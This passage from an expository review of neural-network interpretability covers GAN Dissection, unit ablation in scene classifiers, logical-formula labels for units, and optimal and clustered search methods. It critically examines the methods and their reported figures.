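The next studies examined networks that produce images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that converts a list of random numbers into an image. The generator is trained alongside a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Units in the generator's convolutional layers have activation maps, so researchers can check whether a unit is active where a tree will appear. But a newly generated image has no human-drawn outlines of trees to compare with those maps.

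*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used a segmentation network, which automatically assigns a concept to each pixel. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) also applied this approach to a classifier. According to the paper's project page, this made it possible to test a network on the kind of images it was trained on. The classifier had learned from Places365 photographs, and the researchers could score its units on Places365 photographs it had not seen, even though no one had outlined the concepts in them by hand.

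Xiao, Liu and colleagues introduced the segmentation network in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018). It is a ResNet with extra layers that combine coarse maps from late in the network with finer ones from earlier. Separate branches predict scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures.

The segmentation network was trained on Broden+, a revised version of Broden with 57,095 images. Xiao and colleagues merged similar concepts and kept only objects that appear in at least 50 images and cover at least 50,000 pixels in total. This left 335 object classes, compared with 584 in Broden. If the ADE20K annotator ignored objects behind glass, the network could learn to ignore them too.

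Bau and colleagues state that they scored each unit against 1,825 concepts, compared with 1,197 in Broden. Their own breakdown gives 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, a total of 1,823. The researchers created most of the parts without labelling, by dividing the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, which added four "parts" per object class. If they did this for all 335 classes, these halves account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts, and fewer than 500 other concepts remain. The list has no scenes or textures. The new vocabulary was therefore narrower than Broden in most respects, and its detector counts are not comparable with those from 2017.

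### How errors in the masks affect labels

The segmentation network makes many mistakes. The table shows its accuracy on Broden+ images that Xiao and colleagues held back from training.

| Category | Mean IoU | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23.4% | 77.1% |
| Parts | 28.8% | 46.9% |
| Materials | 54.2% | 84.5% |

The two measures differ so much for objects because mean IoU gives every class equal weight, while common classes such as wall and sky make up most of the pixels. The network probably segments the common classes well and many of the rare ones poorly.

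If a unit's mask matched an object's true outlines exactly, its score against the predicted masks would equal the segmentation network's own IoU for that object. At the average IoU of 0.234, the unit would still pass the cut-off of 0.04. If the segmentation network almost never found the object, the unit would fail or be labelled as something else.

Errors by the segmentation network can also raise a unit's score, a risk that human outlines do not carry. The segmentation network is a convolutional network that started from ImageNet weights. If it and the network under study both mistake the same pattern for grass, their masks will agree, and the unit will seem to be a better grass detector than it is.

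*GAN Dissection* checks its labels against human judgement for 512 units in a generator of living rooms. People agreed on a word for 201 of the units. The method gave 154 of these a label with an IoU above 0.05, and most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels, or 97 per cent (the paper gives 96). This figure leaves out the 47 units that people could name but that had no label above the threshold. If these count as failures, the method succeeded on 74 per cent of the 201 units, close to the 71 per cent of labels that raters had accepted in the fifth layer of AlexNet in 2017.

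Some of the 47 failures occurred because the segmentation network had no label for the concept. One such unit consistently produced white bars along the top and bottom of the image. The network's fixed set of labels limits the method just as Broden's did, and models that could produce a mask for any text prompt came only later.

One of the five labels that raters rejected was "ceiling", which the method gave to a unit that people called "sofa". The people had seen the 20 images that activated the unit most, which mainly showed sofas. Across 1,000 images, the unit was active more often on ceilings, so the method's label may well describe it better.

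Unrealistic images caused a different kind of error. The segmentation network labeled parts of an older GAN's distorted bedroom pictures as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues left out the units whose most activating images looked least like real photographs, which removed many of the false labels.

### Two ways to set the threshold

*GAN Dissection* also changed how a unit's activation mask is made. Instead of keeping a fixed share of activations, it chose a separate threshold t for each pair of unit and concept, the one that maximises

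I(a > t; c) / H(a > t, c)

where a is the unit's activation at a pixel and c is whether the pixel belongs to the concept. H is the total uncertainty about the two yes-or-no facts, and I is the part of it that they share. The ratio is 1 if knowing one always settles the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers chose t on one set of images and calculated the IoU on another.

A unit can therefore have a large mask for a large concept, so its score is not capped at a low value as it would be with a fixed mask size. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a generator of living rooms matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

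The 2020 study went back to a fixed share, the top 1 per cent of activations. A concept can therefore cover as much as 25 per cent of the pixels and still reach the 0.04 cut-off, up from 12.5 per cent, which is another reason not to compare the counts directly.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

The classifier in the 2020 study was a VGG-16 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25).

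Unit 150 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the network was trained only on scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. They classified an image as containing an aeroplane if the unit's highest activation was above 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which is the average of the accuracies on images with and without aeroplanes.

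The unit clearly carries information about aeroplanes outside its training data. Like Gale and colleagues' monarch unit, it would still be a poor detector on its own, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the unit is equally accurate on aeroplanes and other images, about 17 aeroplanes and 1,440 other images in every 10,000 would pass the threshold.

To find out what the units do, Bau and colleagues ranked them by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for a given scene on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images without retraining it. The table gives their results for "ski resort". Accuracy here measures how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, with equal weight on both, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

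| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The balanced measure understates the effect of removing units. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, its score of 81.4 per cent with all its units means it finds about 63 per cent of the ski resorts. It finds about 28 per cent without the four most important units, and about 7 per cent without the 20 most important.

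The same pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Each class therefore depends mainly on a small part of the layer, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results for AlexNet.

The four most important units for ski resorts had the plausible labels snow, mountain, house and tree. But the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused and looked at the labels afterwards, so the figures in the table would be the same if the labels were wrong. A comparison across the layer gives better evidence. Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher IoUs than units that were important for one class or none. This fits the finding that class selectivity predicts overall importance poorly, since a unit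 that helps with many scenes cannot be very selective for one.

Bau and colleagues also used the labels to examine adversarial attacks, in which a change too small to see makes a network misclassify an image. One attack changed the network's classification of an image from "ski resort" to "bedroom". It reduced the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and increased those of units for beds, heads and sofas in places where the picture had none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and to the false one.

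### Switching objects on and off in generated images

A generator produces an image from its units' activations, whereas a classifier's units respond to objects already in the image. Researchers can therefore change a unit in a generator and see what happens to the object in the image.

*GAN Dissection* measured this in two ways. Ablation sets a group of units to zero, and insertion sets them to a high value that is typical of places where the object appears. Let s(x) be the share of image x that the segmentation network assigns to the object. The average causal effect of the group is

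δ = E[s(x with the units inserted)] − E[s(x with the units ablated)]

where E is the average over many images and positions. The researchers divided by the object's usual share so that they could compare rare objects with common ones.

Testing every group of 20 units out of 512 would take far too long. Instead, GAN Dissection gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to ablate or insert it. It started the weights in proportion to the units' IoUs and adjusted them to increase δ, with a penalty on large weights to keep the group small. It then kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

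Removing 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can hardly leave out objects that define a scene, such as chairs in a conference room. They did not test this. It is also possible that more units contribute to such objects, so removing 20 leaves enough to draw them.

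They also repaired a generator by removing units. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 units whose most activating images had visible flaws. Removing these units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from the choice of units.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues selected units by label alone. In a generator of church exteriors, they set the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees to zero, which reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 images. Buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. This tests labels more directly than the ski resort experiment, because the researchers chose the units by label first and the label matched what then disappeared. But nearly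 half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help to produce trees. The researchers also used the same segmentation network to choose the units and count the pixels, so any systematic error in how it identifies trees would affect both steps.

An experiment with doors showed that a unit's effect depends on its surroundings. The researchers forced 20 door units to a high value at one position at a time. A door appeared when the position was on a building, especially over an existing window, and its size and style suited the building. Almost nothing happened in the sky or on a tree. *GAN Dissection* had found that the same kind of change grew much larger as it passed through the later layers if it was in a place where a door would appear. The later layers evidently suppress doors in unsuitable places, but Bau and colleagues could not explain how. "Door" is therefore an incomplete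 description of what these units do, because the result also depends on the other activations.

In a generator of kitchen images, unit 314 matched parts of windows. A threshold on its highest activation predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether an image would have a large window, defined as one that covers more than 5 per cent of the image. But the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive, so the unit is not necessary for windows, as Fong and Vedaldi's results for combinations of units would lead one to expect. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units can produce windows too.

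### What removal shows about a label

If removing a unit lowers accuracy on a class, the network was using that unit to recognize the class. This answers the worry that a match is only a correlation, and it partly meets Freiesleben's condition that removing a unit should remove the concept's role in predictions. But it does not confirm that the unit's label is right. Removing the bed unit would lower accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels just as much if the unit responded to pillows or blankets. Telling these apart would require images that show beds without bedding, or the reverse. Generators give stronger evidence because the object itself disappears from the image, but the test removes 20 units together, so it does not show that each one is labelled correctly.

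A lack of damage is harder to interpret, because if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them may change little even when that information is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that this could explain why ablation studies had reached conflicting results. The damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation hurt a network more than setting them to zero.

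Leavitt and Morcos raise a further limitation, which is that ablation only tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. In a 20-layer ResNet that sorts pictures into ten classes, they reduced average selectivity to about two fifths of its usual level with no loss of accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of roughly 2 per cent. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on a harder task with more classes, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked that the selectivity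 had not moved from single units to mixtures of units.

Meta AI (2020) concludes from this work that researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The experiments show that a network can recognise cats without cat units, but an ordinary network with such units may still rely on them, as the losses in single classes suggest. The experiments measured selectivity only for whole classes, so they leave open whether a network could do without units for snow, wheels or beds.

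Finally, a unit's label comes from only the top 1 per cent of its activations, but ablation sets all of them to zero. If the bed unit also responds weakly to sofas and the network uses that response, removing the unit could reduce accuracy on "living room" for a reason that the label "bed" does not cover.

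## Labels built from logical formulas, 2020 to 2026

A single concept cannot fully describe a unit like Fong and Vedaldi's unit 66, which responded to sheep, horses and cows. The label "sheep OR horse OR cow" would be more accurate. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced a way to find such labels automatically by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

### How the search builds a formula

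A formula, like a single concept, has a mask. The mask of "water OR river" contains every pixel with at least one of the two labels, and the mask of "water AND NOT blue" contains the water pixels that lack the label "blue". Mu and Andreas compare the formula's mask with the unit's activation mask, using the same IoU and 0.5 per cent threshold as Network Dissection.

Mu and Andreas used the ADE20K photographs in Broden, whose 1,105 concepts give about 12 billion three-concept formulas. Scoring every formula would take too long, so they used beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step. The first step scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. The second joins each of these ten to every other concept with OR, AND or AND NOT, scores the roughly 33,000 results, and again keeps ten. The search continues until the formulas reach a maximum length, and the formula with the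 highest IoU becomes the label.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used logical formulas of concepts to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365. With one concept per unit, as in Network Dissection, the mean IoU was 0.059. With up to ten concepts it was 0.099, and longer formulas added little.

A longer label can describe more of what a unit responds to. For unit 106, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula joins bullrings, pitches, three baseball terms and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was just the highest-scoring single concept. The exclusions are easy to misread, because AND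 NOT can only remove pixels that the rest of the formula already covers, such as a pitch in a photograph labelled "football field".

### Meaningful and polysemantic units

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 88 units (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31 per cent) were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

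For 50 of the meaningful units, the formula combined words with related meanings, such as kinds of tower. For 10, it narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For the remaining 28, it combined things that look alike but whose names have no obvious connection. Mu and Andreas concluded that one of these units, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

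In this last group, the formula is only a clue to the common feature, and a person has to look at the images to find it. If the label itself has to make sense, the count drops to 60 of the 128 units, or 47 per cent. Another person might also have separated "looks alike" from "unrelated" differently, and Mu and Andreas do not report a second person's judgements.

The table gives four of the units that they list in an appendix.

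| Unit | Formula with up to three concepts | IoU with 1 concept | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | Mu and Andreas's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 | Fields of plants |
| 16 | indoor ice rink OR indoor basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 | Polysemantic: gyms, windmills, other |
| 24 | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 | Polysemantic: beds, fireplaces, other |
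| 29 | house OR porch OR town house | 0.088 | 0.092 | 0.093 | House facades |

A unit with a higher IoU is not necessarily more coherent. Unit 16's IoU rose the most in the table, partly because its ten-concept formula added windmills and fire escapes to the sports halls. Unit 24's IoU barely rose, and its formula omits the beds that Mu and Andreas saw in its images.

### Does a long list explain a unit or only fit it?

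As with Fong and Vedaldi's combinations of units, allowing longer formulas can't lower the best IoU, so only a rise on new images would be good evidence that the extra concepts describe the unit. Mu and Andreas scored the formulas on the same images they had used to find them.

How easily a concept can join an OR list follows from the definition of IoU. Suppose the current formula shares I pixels with the unit's mask and the union of the two has U pixels. A new concept adds a pixels that lie inside the unit's mask and b pixels that lie outside it. The score becomes

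(I + a) / (U + b)

which is higher than I / U whenever a / b is greater than I / U. At an IoU of 0.05, one new pixel inside the mask is enough to pay for nearly 20 outside it. A concept can therefore improve the formula even if the unit ignores 95 per cent of it.

Covering about 5 per cent of a concept's pixels is still a real test when the concept is common, since a randomly placed mask would cover only about 0.5 per cent of them, but it may not be when the concept is rare. Suppose a scene has ten photographs, each labelled as a whole. If the unit's mask fills half of one photograph and is empty in the other nine, it covers 5 per cent of the scene, and adding the scene to the formula raises an IoU of 0.05. Many of the terms in the long formulas are scenes, for which Broden has few images.

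Formulas also avoid the limit that mask size places on IoU. Joining small concepts with OR makes a larger mask, and combining a large concept with another using AND makes a smaller one, so some of the gain in IoU may come from a better match in area.

Across 28 of the units in the appendix, the average IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.088 with up to three and 0.102 with up to ten, so the first two additions account for two thirds of the gain. Seven of these units fall below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 with one concept, but all 28 pass with up to three. Formulas make the cut-off much easier to reach, so counts of interpretable units at different formula lengths aren't comparable.

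Mu and Andreas also point out that longer formulas are more distinctive. When each label was a single concept, 15 units were labelled "pool table" and only 42 per cent of the labels belonged to just one unit. With formulas of three concepts, 97 per cent did. They take this as evidence that the units are specialised. But there are billions of possible formulas, so two units that respond to the same things will rarely get exactly the same one. "Sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop", for example, count as different labels.

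Short formulas whose parts belong together, such as the one for unit 7, probably describe the unit better than a single word. The last few terms of a ten-concept formula deserve much less trust. One could check them by testing each on new images. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) use an image generator to make pictures of a label, then measure whether the unit responds to them more than to ordinary photographs. They compared several labelling methods this way but did not test Mu and Andreas's formulas.

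### Accuracy when a unit is active

Mu and Andreas next asked whether units with better explanations help the network classify images correctly. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on images that activated the unit. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU (correlation 0.31).

Mu and Andreas then repeated the analysis on a network that performs natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Instead of pixels, they compared the sentence pairs that activate a unit with the pairs that have some simple property, such as a certain word in the second sentence. Here the correlation was −0.60, so the network did worse when the easily explained units were active.

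The difference probably comes from the concepts. Recognising beds and trees is a sensible way to classify scenes, but single words are a poor guide to whether one sentence contradicts another. One unit responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the network towards "contradiction", a shortcut that often works in the training data. In the sentence task, a unit that a simple rule describes well is therefore likely to rely on a shortcut.

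Neither correlation shows that the units cause the accuracy. Some scenes are easier to classify than others, and a unit that matches a distinctive scene will be active mostly on easy images. In the image network, the correlation of 0.31 also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between units.

### Pasting an igloo into a corridor

If a formula describes a unit correctly, we should be able to use it to change the network's predictions. Mu and Andreas studied the final layer before classification, so they could read off how strongly each unit counts towards each class. They looked for units that supported a class for a questionable reason and edited images by hand to exploit those units.

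One unit that contributed to the prediction "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Pasting a cradle into a picture of a street changed the answer to "fire escape", as the vertical-rails formula would suggest. A unit that contributed to "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue, and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

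The igloo worked at many sizes and positions, but the cradle was less reliable. If the pasted object was too small, the network's prediction usually didn't change.

Mu and Andreas also tried the edited images on three other networks trained on Places365. The blue water caused errors in several of them, but the igloo did not. They suggest that the blue water mistake reflects a bias in the training photographs, and that the igloo mistake is peculiar to the network they examined.

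These are a few chosen examples, and Mu and Andreas don't report how often such edits fail. They also didn't switch off the units to check that the edits worked through them. The blue water example is weaker, since it also changed the answers of networks that had different units. Still, no one would think to paste an igloo into a corridor without the formula, so the formulas at least helped them find weaknesses they might otherwise have missed.

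### Positions and hierarchies

Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for later work. In 2022, Harth added relative position to the formulas, so that a label can require one concept to be close to another. This could help describe units that respond to an object only in a certain setting. AND cannot express that combination unless the two concepts share pixels.

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu instead used WordNet, a database that links English words to broader and narrower ones. They matched its concepts to single units and to weighted combinations of units. With this hierarchy, a unit that responds to sheep, horses and cows could have the label "hoofed animal" rather than a list. Later researchers also applied formulas to weaker activations and to masks made from text prompts.

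### Why beam search can miss the best formula

Beam search discards a concept that scores poorly alone, even if it would have been part of the best formula. Suppose a unit is active on pixels 1 to 4, and three concepts cover these pixels:

| Concept | Pixels | Shared with the unit | Union with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| B | 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

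With a beam of one, the search keeps only A. The best formula it can build from A is "A OR C", which covers pixels 1 to 5 and has an IoU of 4/5 = 0.8. "B OR C" covers exactly pixels 1 to 4 and has an IoU of 1, but the search never evaluates it because it dropped B and C in the first step.

A beam of two would find the right answer here. But with more than a thousand concepts, a beam of ten can fail in the same way if ten other concepts score slightly better at the start. Large concepts such as floors, ceilings and colours are especially likely to drop out because their size keeps their own IoU low, even though they can be very useful in combination. For example, "floor AND corridor" is a good label for a unit that responds to the floors of corridors, though "floor" alone may be a poor one.

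### A search that guarantees the best formula

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those up to a chosen length. It avoids scoring most formulas by calculating upper bounds on their IoU.

The limits depend on splitting the pixels into those with exactly one label and those with several. The IoU then becomes

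IoU = (I₁ + I₂) / (n + E₁ + E₂)

where n is the size of the unit's mask, I₁ and I₂ are the formula's pixels inside that mask with one label and with several, and E₁ and E₂ are the formula's pixels outside it. In the example above, pixels 1, 2 and 3 have two labels each, and pixels 4 and 5 have one. For "A OR C", I₁ is 1, I₂ is 3, E₁ is 1 and E₂ is 0, which gives (1 + 3) / (4 + 1) = 0.8 as before. The split doesn't change the score, but it separates the part that is easy to predict from the part that is not.

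For pixels with only one label, the program can work out the new I₁ and E₁ from stored counts, without comparing any masks. When OR adds a new concept to a formula, the concept's single-label pixels are added to the total, because no other concept covers them. AND removes all single-label pixels, since none of them can have both labels. AND NOT leaves the formula's single-label pixels unchanged.

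For pixels with several labels, the counts give only a range. Suppose a unit's mask has 40 such pixels in one image, of which one concept covers 30 and another covers 20. OR covers 30 pixels if the 20 all lie within the 30, and all 40 if the two concepts overlap as little as possible. AND covers 20 pixels in the first case and 10 in the second. If two concepts are known never to share a pixel in any image, the program can add their counts to get an exact total.

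The search also requires an upper limit for unfinished formulas. For OR, this limit assumes that the formula could gain the largest counts that any concepts have in each image. The estimate is never too low, but it is usually too high because no single concept is likely to have the largest count in every image.

The search then works through the partial formulas, starting with the one that could reach the highest IoU. If one partial formula is certain to lead to an IoU of 0.06 and no formula that starts with "sky AND" can exceed 0.05, the search discards all the "sky AND" formulas. To save time, it first estimates the limits from totals for the whole dataset, then calculates them image by image only for the remaining candidates. It stops when nothing left could beat the best formula it has found. Because the upper limits are never too low, it can't have discarded a better one.

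La Rosa and Gilpin tested the search on 50 units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They used formulas of up to three concepts and, for comparison, a beam size of five. The table shows the average time per unit.

| Probe dataset | Concepts | Do concepts overlap? | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search guided by the new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
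| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 25 | No | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| ADE20K, extended version | 847 | No | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| Broden | 1,198 | Yes | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

On Broden, the optimal search calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per unit on average, compared with 53,775 for ordinary beam search. It still took about as long as ordinary beam search because it had to estimate limits for more than 100 million formulas. At 96 minutes per unit, labelling all 512 units would take 34 days on the single graphics card that La Rosa and Gilpin used. The guided beam search would take about 17 hours, and a search heuristic that La Rosa and colleagues published in 2023 would be slightly faster.

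La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring every formula would have taken 400 million hours, a figure they repeat in slides for *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*. This looks far too high. Their expression for the number of formulas gives about 15 billion for Broden, and at the 0.005 seconds they assume for each, scoring them all would take about 21,000 hours per unit. They seem to have multiplied the 0.005 seconds by the number of separate operations instead of the number of formulas. Even by the lower figure, the optimal search is about 13,000 times faster than scoring every formula.

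The guarantee applies only to formulas built by adding one new concept at a time. The formula "(Table AND kitchen) OR (bed AND bedroom)" does not have this form, so the search would give some other label to a unit that it describes perfectly. The search also slows down when no formula fits a unit well, because many candidates then have similar limits. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the optimal search only for the units that seem interpretable.

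### How much beam search had missed

La Rosa and Gilpin report that 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from beam search are not optimal when concepts overlap. The table gives their results for three networks on Broden. The last two columns show the mean IoU over the units for which the two searches gave different results.

| Network | Formulas not optimal | Of these, share with different concepts | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
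|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The slides add a result of 26 per cent for EfficientViT, a more recent network.

These percentages include formulas that have the same IoU as the optimal one but connect the concepts differently. Without these ties, the shares in the table fall to about 7, 23 and 28 per cent. One example shows why La Rosa and Gilpin count ties. Beam search produced "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset has a ball pit in a dining room, so the data don't support this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't imply it. The two formulas have the same IoU, so it can't be used to choose between them.

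The improvements in IoU are small, about 5 or 6 per cent of the original score, but the label can change substantially. For unit 56 of the ResNet, beam search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. The optimal formula, "(table OR chair) AND dining room", has an IoU of 0.051 and is easier to understand. La Rosa and Gilpin found that the formulas beam search missed often use AND or AND NOT, as one would expect if it drops large concepts too early.

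Mu and Andreas used a beam of ten, but unit 30 suggests that their formulas were no less affected. Both papers examined a unit with this number in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and both beam searches found the same three concepts, "balcony interior", "dinette" and "control tower", with an IoU of about 0.088, so it is almost certainly the same unit. Mu and Andreas's longer formula for it reached only 0.089. The optimal formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", scores 0.100 with three concepts. Here a better search raised the IoU more than a longer formula did, although one unit can't show how often that happens.

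For other units the difference is too small to matter. The best formula for unit 45 is "(house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof", with an IoU of 0.1633. Beam search found the same formula with "manufactured home" in place of "outdoor garage", which scored 0.1632. A slightly different set of photographs could easily reverse the order, so there is little reason to prefer either formula. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that the search could return all formulas within a set distance of the best score. For unit 45, these would show that houses and roofs are the stable part of the label and the excluded concept is nearly arbitrary.

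## Looking beyond the highest activations, 2023 to 2026

Network Dissection and most formula labels treat all but the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations as zero. A unit that responded strongly to snow and half as strongly to dogs would therefore have the same IoU with "snow" as one that did not respond to dogs at all. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a similar unit in the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Unit 136 responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The earlier labelling methods tested in the paper identified only the snow.

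### Does the network use the weaker activations?

To find out how much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest images, Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of the ResNet-50 to zero in turn. They recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 ImageNet images, and averaged the two changes into one impact I(x) per image. They then ranked the images by the unit's mean activation and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction β:

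TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Top images included | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last stage | Average over all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

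In the last stage, each of the top 100 images has about ten times the impact of an average image, but together they account for only 2 per cent of the total. No row corresponds exactly to Network Dissection, whose threshold applies to positions in the activation maps. With 7 × 7 maps, the top 0.5 per cent of positions is about one position for every four images, so a label could be based on up to a quarter of the images.

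The figures probably overstate how evenly the effect is spread. The formula ignores the sign of each change, so small random changes on thousands of images add up. Setting a unit to zero also removes its ordinary background activation, which affects images where its activation was not unusual.

La Rosa and colleagues blocked one range of activations at a time in an 18-layer ResNet. Blocking the top 0.5 per cent changed 12.9 per cent of the network's predictions. When they divided the activations into five ranges, blocking the lowest changed 9.7 per cent of predictions, and blocking any one of the other four changed 11.6 to 13.8 per cent. The strongest activations therefore have an effect far out of proportion to their number, but the network also uses the rest, which a 2017 Network Dissection label leaves out.

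### A formula for each range

Clustered Compositional Explanations, which La Rosa and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each unit five labels. It collects the unit's non-zero activations over the probe dataset and sorts them into five groups with K-means, an algorithm that puts each number in the group whose average is closest. The lowest and highest values in a group, τ₁ and τ₂, define a range. The activation mask for that range contains the pixels where the enlarged activation map lies between τ₁ and τ₂. A beam search then finds the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU for that mask. If the method used a single range starting at the 2017 threshold and one concept per label, it would be the same as Network Dissection.

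La Rosa and colleagues used clustering because dividing the activations at fixed percentiles could split a unit's responses to one concept between two ranges. They chose five ranges because adding more mostly repeated the same labels.

Five ranges require five searches, and an ordinary search took more than an hour per unit. La Rosa and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on each formula's IoU and compute the actual value only if the limit is high enough. For every image, the program stores the size of each concept's mask, the mask's overlap with the unit's mask, and two rectangles. The smallest rectangle that encloses the concept limits how far two concepts can overlap, and the largest rectangle that fits inside the concept can guarantee some overlap.

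Suppose a unit's mask has 100 pixels in an image. "Sky" covers 300 pixels, 40 of them in the mask, and "tree" covers 200, with 30 in the mask. The formula "sky OR tree" can share at most 70 pixels with the unit. If the enclosing rectangles overlap by 50 pixels, the two concepts cover at least 300 + 200 − 50 = 450 pixels, so

IoU ≤ 70 / (100 + 450 − 70) = 0.146

Without the rectangles, the search would have to allow for the trees lying entirely within the sky, and the limit would be 70 / (100 + 300 − 70) = 0.212. A search that had already found a formula with an IoU of 0.15 could skip this one only if it used the rectangles. The real calculation adds up these estimates over all images.

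Ordinary beam search scored an average of 39,656 formulas per unit. Using the concepts' sizes reduced this to 23,602, and the full set of measurements reduced it to 129, which took less than two minutes. The limit is never too low, so the faster search finds a formula as good as ordinary beam search does.

### What IoU leaves out

La Rosa and colleagues also report several other measures, because a single IoU can hide very different kinds of match. Activation coverage is the share of the unit's mask that lies on the label, and detection accuracy is the share of the label's pixels that lie in the unit's mask. Together they determine the IoU:

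1/IoU = 1/(activation coverage) + 1/(detection accuracy) − 1

An IoU of 0.05 can mean that half of the unit's mask lies on the concept but covers only 5 per cent of it, or that only 5 per cent of the mask lies on the concept but covers half of it. The table gives averages for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, scored on ADE20K images.

| Activations used | Label | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
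|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | One concept | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Top 0.5% | Formula | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Highest range | Formula | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Fourth range | Formula | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
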